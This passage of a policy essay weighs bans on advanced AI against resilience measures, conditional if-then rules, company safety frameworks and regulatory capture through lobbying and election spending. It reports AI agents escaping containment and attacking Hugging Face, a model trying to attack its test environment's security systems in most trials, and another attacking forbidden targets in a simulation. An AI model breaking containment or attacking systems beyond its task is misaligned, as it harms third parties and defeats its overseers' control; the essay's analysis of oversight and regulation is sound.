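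Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains how resilience works. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to the internet. Some of the testing tools found flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, defenders gained more from them than attackers did. The essay also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons, measures that would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

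In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of bans because the restrictions would have to keep expanding. Other developers can match the leading models within months, so a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability scarce would soon have to restrict downloadable models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. If a restriction gains only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan would want that time used to strengthen defences.

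The essay describes three features that make a government intervention extraordinary, and therefore harder to justify: it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The British and American bans clearly have the first feature. But when an AI system escapes without anyone misusing it, its developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. A bill that Parliament debates and passes is also normal lawmaking, although the home secretary's emergency orders would be less so. By the essay's criteria, a statute against loss of control is easier to defend than an executive order against misuse.

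The attack on Hugging Face came after both essays, and it weakens the argument somewhat. Resilience would still have helped, since a site with fewer flaws is harder to break into. But Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss human attackers who get hold of a capable model, and here the attackers were agents already running inside a leading AI company. It makes sense to put requirements on that company as well as on every possible victim. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a practical weakness in their alternative, which is that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They call governments' efforts at resilience "underwhelming".

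*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology* on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. But it suggests that the original essay's policy conclusions may be right, because slowing AI development would also slow the development of defences. Someone can therefore take loss of control very seriously and still oppose a ban.

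The normal-technology view also weakens Castro's objection. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that new abilities affect the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and organisations have to change how they work. If they are right, an 18-month pause would do less harm than Castro implies, since hospitals would still be learning to use the models they already had. The same reasoning would not reduce the harm from a permanent ban.

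### Laws that fix today's understanding

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need approval before they create something. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach in the institute's *Weekend Interview*. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses.

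Encryption is a good example for his side. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If legislators had permanently banned strong encryption because it helped criminals, they would have unknowingly prevented much of electronic commerce.

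In testimony to Congress in 2025, Thierer warned that American AI companies could be squeezed between overzealous European regulation and excessive rules from states such as California. Europe has since postponed some of its main requirements, though New York has followed California's lead. The escapes of 2026 are a more serious problem for his position, because an AI system that breaks into another company's live systems is a concrete threat by any ordinary standard. His exception for such threats therefore seems to allow some regulation of the models that can do this, though that doesn't mean it would allow a ban on AGI.

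Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He still thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). On his view, legislators who regulate AGI today are probably regulating the wrong kind of system.

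Some of his specific predictions have failed. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His general claim is harder to dismiss, because today's models still have trouble learning on the job, and their success in mathematics does not show that they can overcome this.

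If LeCun is right, a pause based on training computation would hold back useful language models and might miss an AGI with a quite different design. A ban based on what a system can do would restrict language-model companies much less, because their models would never fall under it. But he gives no reason to think that current methods are safe. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, even though it may be nowhere near human-level intelligence in his sense.

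Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a threshold can go out of date. Its original safety policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further tests instead. By July 2026, when it published version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had revised the policy eight times in less than three years, more often than any legislature amends a criminal statute. The same freedom to revise let Anthropic remove its promise to pause.

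### Safety research without new models

Castro wants safety research to proceed "alongside the development of increasingly capable AI", reasoning that some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, so researchers cannot learn to prevent it without training those models.

OpenAI has evidence that newer models can behave better. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models given very difficult hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and that the more capable Astra never did. A ban that took effect after Sol would have stopped the industry at the worse-behaved model. But Astra attacked forbidden targets in the British AI Security Institute's simulation, so its good result in OpenAI's test did not carry over to every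 situation.

OpenAI's conduct counts against Castro's word "alongside". In August 2026 the company stopped some of its training for two weeks to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company had been doing safety and capability work at the same time, and it concluded that some of the capability work had to wait for the safety work.

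A long pause would harm safety research more than a short one, because findings about old models might not apply to the models companies built afterward. During a short pause, researchers would still have plenty to study, since nobody can yet explain why existing models do what they do.

### False reassurance and a sudden jump

A government that has banned superintelligence might do less to prepare for it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made powerful models much cheaper to train, a country that had relied on a ban would have few other defences, so it would suffer more damage when "the dam eventually breaks".

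OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the attack on Hugging Face, concluding that the company should not rely only on isolating its models. OpenAI kept isolating them and added monitoring and other defences. A legislature could likewise combine a ban with measures to improve resilience. Sobel's bill goes some way towards this by requiring ministers to plan for a superintelligence and rehearse the plan. The objection is stronger against the Sanders bill if Congress funds a new department to enforce the ban but gives no money to the hospitals that an escaped system might attack.

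A related worry is that AI would advance suddenly once the ban ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the transition more gradual, because there would be less of a "compute overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that companies could use all at once when a restriction ends.

Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts three years, during which the world's stock of AI chips doubles annually and the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. The stock would grow eightfold, and each chip would do the work that about 23 did at the start, so companies would end the ban with roughly 180 times as much effective computing power as when it began. Without a ban, they would have reached that level gradually, over several generations of models, and could have learned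 from each one.

This calculation probably overstates the jump. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for large training runs, and researchers would find efficiencies more slowly if they could not test ideas on large models. Some overhang is still likely, because the chips that run today's chatbots can also train new models. Altman's company has since become one of the biggest buyers of computing power, which adds to the stock he was worried about. A legislature could reduce the jump by raising the permitted amount of computation gradually and requiring tests at each step.

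### What would a company have to do after a worrying test?

To compare a ban with the narrower rules, suppose that in March 2027 a large AI company in California gives an unreleased model three weeks and a supply of chips. Without help, the model designs and runs twenty experiments, discards the failures and finds a way to make training 10% cheaper. The company can now let the model improve its own successor, but the model has not harmed anyone or broken into anything.

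California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would require the company to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. The company would have to send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. It would also have to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a good score on a test doesn't count as one. The law wouldn't stop the company from using the model the next day unless its own framework did. The company could be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework.

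New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works in much the same way, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such rule. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and relies on outside audits as well as disclosure. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run or had described the result misleadingly. This is valuable because the public would otherwise have only the company's word. But if the company had run the tests and described the results accurately, the auditor would have no reason to object to the research.

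OpenAI has let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such assessors might hear about the test long before a regulator would. The arrangement is voluntary, so the company could end it.

Liability law would not require the company to do anything in March, because nobody has suffered a loss. But if the company deployed the model and one of its agents disabled a hospital's computers six months later, the hospital's lawyers could use the March test to argue that the company should have foreseen the danger. That prospect might lead a cautious company to improve its safeguards as soon as it saw the result, though a less scrupulous one might stop running tests that could be used against it in court.

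Liability also works poorly when the harm is too large for the company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster. Under his proposal, Hugging Face might recover far more than the cost of cleaning up its systems. This would give companies a reason to care about near misses, but courts would have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that did not happen.

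### How a conditional rule works

A conditional rule, often called an if-then rule, sets out in advance what must happen if a model gains a certain ability.

1. **The trigger.** The law names the ability, such as completing a set of AI research projects without human help, and a test for it. The company must tell a regulator when a model passes.
2. **The safeguard.** The company must show that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors record its work and can stop it, and that thieves could not easily steal its weights.
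3. **The pause.** If the company cannot show this within, say, 30 days, it must stop training the model and using it for research until it can.

Ideally, an outside body would check both the test and the safeguards. The rule imposes almost no burden if the dangerous ability never appears, which should appeal to anyone who agrees with LeCun. A company with adequate safeguards may continue, so the rule is not a red line, but it has the same effect as a ban until such safeguards exist.

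A conditional rule could easily amount to a ban if nobody can meet its condition. For the most dangerous models, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for protections that the company now thinks it might be unable to put in place alone. For example, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security capable of stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". A legislature that made this level of security a condition would be passing a ban, perhaps without realising it.

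Determining when a rule's trigger has been met is just as difficult. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which is sensible when in doubt, but a company facing a legal duty to stop might decide that its model had not crossed the threshold.

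Automated research raises a similar problem. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was the probable cause. Twenty good experiments in three weeks would not show that either condition had been met. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

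OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two signs that a model has reached its "Critical" level for self-improvement. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks), sustained for several months. A company that waited three months to confirm that pace would go through about three generations before a rule with this trigger applied. A legislature would do better to choose an earlier trigger, even though that would sometimes stop harmless work.

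Suppose that the company's staff decide the model has clearly passed the threshold. The table shows what each approach would then require.

| Rule | What the company must do | Must it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Follow its published framework and disclose its risk assessments | Only if its framework requires it |
| SB 315 | Accept outside audits as well | Probably not |
| Liability | Nothing until the model causes harm | No |
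| Anthropic's current policy | Publish a risk analysis, within 30 days if the model is in internal use | Only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Specify safeguards that meet its "Critical" standard | Yes, until it has specified them |
| Conditional law | Satisfy an outside body that its safeguards work | Yes, if it cannot |
| Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) | Have a person approve each important stage of the research | Yes, if nobody approves the stages |

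The British draft would restrict the company less than its reputation suggests, because the company could keep using the model if an engineer signed off each stage. A conditional rule would be more useful here because it would depend on whether the model could escape and whether anyone would notice.

### How the companies kept their own conditions

Both leading American companies wrote conditional rules for themselves before any legislature wrote such rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Some employees treated this as a firm promise. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the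 policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast.

Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required whatever safeguards would keep risk acceptable at each capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other cases it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

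Anthropic's argument has some merit. If one developer stops and less careful ones continue, the careful developer loses its influence and the risk remains. But Anthropic writes in its current policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped its pledge because it expected the pledge to put it at a disadvantage. This is worse evidence for voluntary promises than a breach under pressure would have been, because the pledge did not last long enough to be tested.

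OpenAI's rule was tested. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting its safety framework on 18 August. It had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, but smaller-scale work continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Two days later it released the model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable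 it has broadly deployed.

On the day of that release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep that promise. That is unfair to OpenAI, which accepted real delays, trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking, and limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users. After another escape in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

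Even so, OpenAI decided what the safeguards should be, judged that it had met them and profited from the release. The two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody can tell how much the threshold alone would have achieved. The framework's "halt" is also weaker than it sounds, since the company can end it by specifying safeguards that it considers good enough. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, remains more protective than that competitor and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

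A statute could fix several of these weaknesses. The company could not change the trigger when it became inconvenient, someone else would judge its safeguards, and its domestic competitors would have to stop under the same conditions. Both companies now say they want shared rules. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Legislators should ask who would write those standards and what would happen if foreign developers ignored them.

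### Making a mistaken ban cheaper

Legislators who still want a ban can limit the harm it would do if they turn out to be wrong. Most ways of doing this also make the ban easier to escape, so it would remove less of the risk.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons expire in 2004. Opponents of an AI ban could likewise end it by blocking a renewal vote, even when the danger was greatest. A sunset clause also doesn't guarantee that a law will be temporary. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on taxing internet access, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. For an AI ban, three to five years might be reasonable. A shorter period would encourage companies to stockpile chips and wait, and a longer one would rely too much on what legislators understood in 2026.

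Scheduled review keeps a law in force while someone checks whether it still makes sense. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend, every year from 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which companies and models the law covers. If legislators ignore the advice, an outdated rule stays in force. They could let the department change the definitions itself, but then an official could quietly narrow a ban the legislature had passed, and companies would have a reason to lobby that official every year.

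Research exemptions would address Castro's worry most directly. OpenAI in effect created one in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first while other projects waited. A legal exemption would be harder to police, because safety research can make products more capable. Training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's intentions, helped turn language models into ChatGPT. If the law exempted any project with a safety purpose, companies would have a reason to label other work as safety research. A better exemption would cover work that stays in a secure facility, uses limited computation and produces nothing for sale. Some useful research would not fit these limits, and a dangerous model could still escape from the facility.

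The conditions for lifting a ban give companies a target. The pause in the Sanders bill ends once the new department is fully staffed and has made its rules, which would show that the government was ready but not that AI had become safer. A condition based on the technology would be better. For example, the ban could end if outside testers tried for six months to make a contained system escape and failed. But companies would then train their systems to pass that test, and might neglect dangers it did not cover.

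A ban that lasts until superintelligence is shown to be controllable also needs a research exemption, because nobody can show this without building something close to a superintelligence. Otherwise, the ban could become permanent by accident. But the exemption would require the government to let a few laboratories do, under guard, the work it had forbidden to everyone else.

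## Could AI developers capture the rules?

A ban that exempts a few guarded laboratories would give the companies running them a valuable privilege and a strong reason to influence who qualifies. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. Critics accuse AI companies of this in two nearly opposite ways. Some say large developers exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will pass rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Others say large developers quietly weaken any rule that would bind them.

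*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from AI may instead expose the public to regulatory capture, because they know little about the technology and must ask the dominant companies to explain it. The resulting rules could be too strict or too weak, depending on what those companies want.

### How to tell one kind of capture from the other

The accusation about shutting out rivals goes back to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. A cash subsidy attracts new firms seeking a share, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation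 in 1938.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this entry-barrier capture. They contrast it with corrosive capture, in which companies make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common. This is probably true of AI companies too, although Carpenter and Moss were not writing about AI.

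Carpenter and Moss also set a standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that evidence could refute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for this, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Showing that a company benefits from a rule isn't enough, since good rules can benefit somebody too. Carpenter and Moss think that, of the cases in American history, the airline regulator comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they call the proof of industry action "elusive". They accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases.

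The best evidence of how AI developers might try to capture the rules is what they ask for, especially in private. Developers that wanted to shut out rivals would ask for costly duties and oppose exemptions for small firms, while those that wanted to escape regulation would ask for a higher threshold, a narrower definition, a voluntary code, or a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

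### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one of these experts said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

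The experts most often described companies setting the agenda (15 of the 17 interviews), for instance by telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. Experts in 4 interviews identified political donations as important, a number that would surely be higher today.

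These numbers show what a small group of well-informed people noticed, not how much each channel changed any law. The researchers chose the experts partly for convenience and excluded current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered, so some may have named channels they would not have thought of themselves. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that companies had already captured American AI policy, and most of the experts did not believe they had.

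*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than others of the same length, while those from universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. Companies that can get private meetings with officials can also try to influence them there, without needing to cite evidence.

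Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked at news coverage of major international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the techniques resemble those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings for ideas about AI that the participants took for granted. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence that a particular law would otherwise have been different. Research like this cannot easily provide that evidence, though it can show that companies try to shape how officials think, or that senators share the industry's assumptions.

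### What the companies asked for

The best-documented case is OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act. In September 2022 the company sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* magazine got the paper through freedom-of-information requests and published it in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

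A month earlier, Sam Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI models above a certain level of capability. These positions are compatible because he was talking about models more powerful than GPT-3. He also said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, which doesn't fit a plan to shut them out.

OpenAI's paper is good evidence that the company wanted to change the Act and tried to do so. Its influence is harder to judge, because other companies and some governments wanted similar changes, and the final Act did impose separate duties on general-purpose models. Weak corrosive capture is plausible but unproven, and a critic would also need to show that the stricter classification would have served the public better.

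The start-up Mistral, like larger companies, wanted softer European rules. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. The American giants were pushing in roughly the same direction in Brussels, whereas one would expect them to push for regulation of frontier models if it were mainly a way to hold back start-ups.

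AI developers disagreed over California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that such rules should come from Congress. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

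In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill that would remove a planned new regulator and limit the state's power to act against a company before a catastrophe occurred. The legislature made some of the changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

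Most large developers opposed SB 1047, which is strong evidence against the idea that the bill was their plan to keep out competitors. But Anthropic's part deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. A red line on loss of control needs enforcement before a catastrophe, and Anthropic, the company most sympathetic to the bill, asked legislators to cut back that enforcement. This may have been a sensible concession to get the bill passed, but Anthropic was still asking for weaker enforcement of rules that would apply to it.

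David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the opposite accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among his company's most important customers. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

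Amodei's reply is largely convincing, though "exempted" slightly overstates the case. A smaller company that trains a frontier model escapes the law's main duties but still has to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents. A more plausible suspicion is that Anthropic wanted to impose its own practices on its large competitors. An expert in the study by Wei and colleagues suggested that big companies sometimes support a law that codifies what they already do, because it costs them little and forces competitors to do the same. SB 53 fits that description well. But if Anthropic's practices are good, forcing OpenAI and Meta to adopt them also serves the public and is not capture.

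OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed two other Californian bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence if someone sued it for an injury. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

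*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for private governance of this kind, partly because a central regulator would be vulnerable to capture. But developers might also capture a private certifier. If a company can choose among several certifiers and pays the one it picks, each certifier has a reason to be lenient. The certificate is also more valuable to the company if it provides a legal defence. AB 1405 would protect the public better if it came with strict rules on who hires the auditor.

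The companies gave up least in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It creates no barrier to entry, because a start-up can ignore it. The accord would be harmful if Congress treated it as a substitute for legislation. A sign of this would be members who had supported a binding bill citing the accord as a reason to wait.

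### What the election money bought

The same disagreement among developers appeared in fundraising for the congressional elections of November 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections through its own groups.

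The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, architect of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

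Bores lost. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, though, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Nor did the candidates it supported reliably agree with its funders. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the funders opposed.

Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture if voters have approved it in repeated elections. Leading the Future's advertisements make it harder to claim that approval, because its strategy was to talk about subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. People who voted for a candidate because of his views on immigration were not approving a policy on frontier models.

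Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, gives the clearest sign of what the group's backers want. It opposes state regulation and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Carpenter and Moss describe this kind of override as a favourite method of deregulation under President George W. Bush. A single national rule can be reasonable, since complying with fifty different laws is expensive, but it becomes corrosive if it is much weaker than the state laws it replaces.

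The two sides spent similar amounts but did not have equal power. To pass a law, Public First needs majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Leading the Future only has to block the bill at one of these steps. Industry opposition may therefore matter more than industry support, even when spending is equal.

People within the same AI company also disagree. After Bores lost, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Anyone who says "the AI industry" wants a particular rule should probably specify which company, and sometimes which people in it.

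### Where a company could influence a red line

A legislature has to make several decisions to turn a red line into a working law, and a developer could try to influence each of them for either purpose.

| Decision | To shut out rivals, it might seek | To escape the rule, it might seek |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the definition | Wording that covers anyone who adapts a downloadable model | Wording that its own models narrowly miss |
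| Setting the threshold | A low one that catches newcomers | A high one, or slow updates |
| Running the tests | Tests that only a large company can afford | Tests it helped to design and can train for |
| Staffing the regulator | Officials who trust established companies | Officials who hope to work for it later |
| Granting exemptions | Approval only for companies with a track record | A broad exemption for research |

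Wei and colleagues heard that companies had pressed for higher compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, and for a broad definition of open-source software, which the Act partly exempts. The annual adjustment of the threshold in the Sanders bill would give companies another chance to lobby for a higher one. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the bill's initial threshold. If it persuades one official to raise the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵, the pause no longer applies to that model, and Congress does not have to vote on the change.

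AI developers could probably influence tests and staff most easily, because so few people understand the technology. A former official from the British AI Security Institute would be very useful to a company that had to pass the institute's tests. One expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever writes the first AI rules will be "highly sought after" by industry.

### Is a flat ban harder to capture than a licence?

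Supporters of red lines can argue that a flat ban leaves companies less to influence. A licensing official decides on each applicant separately, so a company can lobby over its own licence and its competitor's. Under a ban there are no licences to grant. The history of the airline regulator supports this argument. In 1975 a senior Justice Department lawyer, testifying to Congress, blamed the regulator's discretion and how it used it.

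But Stigler's own evidence shows that an industry can shape a flat rule before it passes. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a load of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Officials had no discretion over these limits. Stigler also found that states tended to set lower limits where railway journeys were short and trucks competed best. That is only a correlation, and Carpenter and Moss criticise him for inferring purposes from effects too readily. Still, it is hard to think of a reason for the station rule other than protecting the railways.

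The risk seen with trucks exists in other industries too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, universities and the media, all of which could try to influence an AI regulator. A rule that only a human may make a certain decision can protect people from an unaccountable machine, but it can also protect a profession from a cheaper competitor. A legislature considering a ban on automated legal advice, for example, should be wary if most of the supporting evidence comes from law firms.

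A flat rule can even create an entry barrier by accident. During the pause in the Sanders bill, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their next products, but no newcomer could challenge their existing ones. Neither company is likely to want this trade-off, given how much both have invested in future models, but they might come to like it if the pause lasted for years.

The claim also assumes a flat ban, and neither of the proposed bans on superintelligence is flat. The home secretary's powers in the British draft, such as listing precursor skills, would give companies plenty to lobby about. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would leave much less room for lobbying, because officials would not need to update it every time a company trained a new model.

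A flat ban is probably harder to capture once it is in force, if its terms are plain. It is also easier to block before it passes, because every affected company has a reason to oppose it and none hopes to receive a licence. If an industry does shape a statute in its favour, the mistake is harder to correct than a bad decision by an official. According to work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that Moss and Carpenter summarise, regulation in complex fields that relies on industry's knowledge and partly favours industry can sometimes serve the public better than either a ban or no regulation.

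### Who can afford the paperwork?

A rule can hurt small companies even if nobody meant it to, because of fixed costs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the banking rules Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

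Suppose that an AI law requires tests, audits and reports that cost $10 million a year, whatever the size of the company.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| Just below the threshold | $499 million | 2.0% | 0% |
| Just above the threshold | $501 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Large | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

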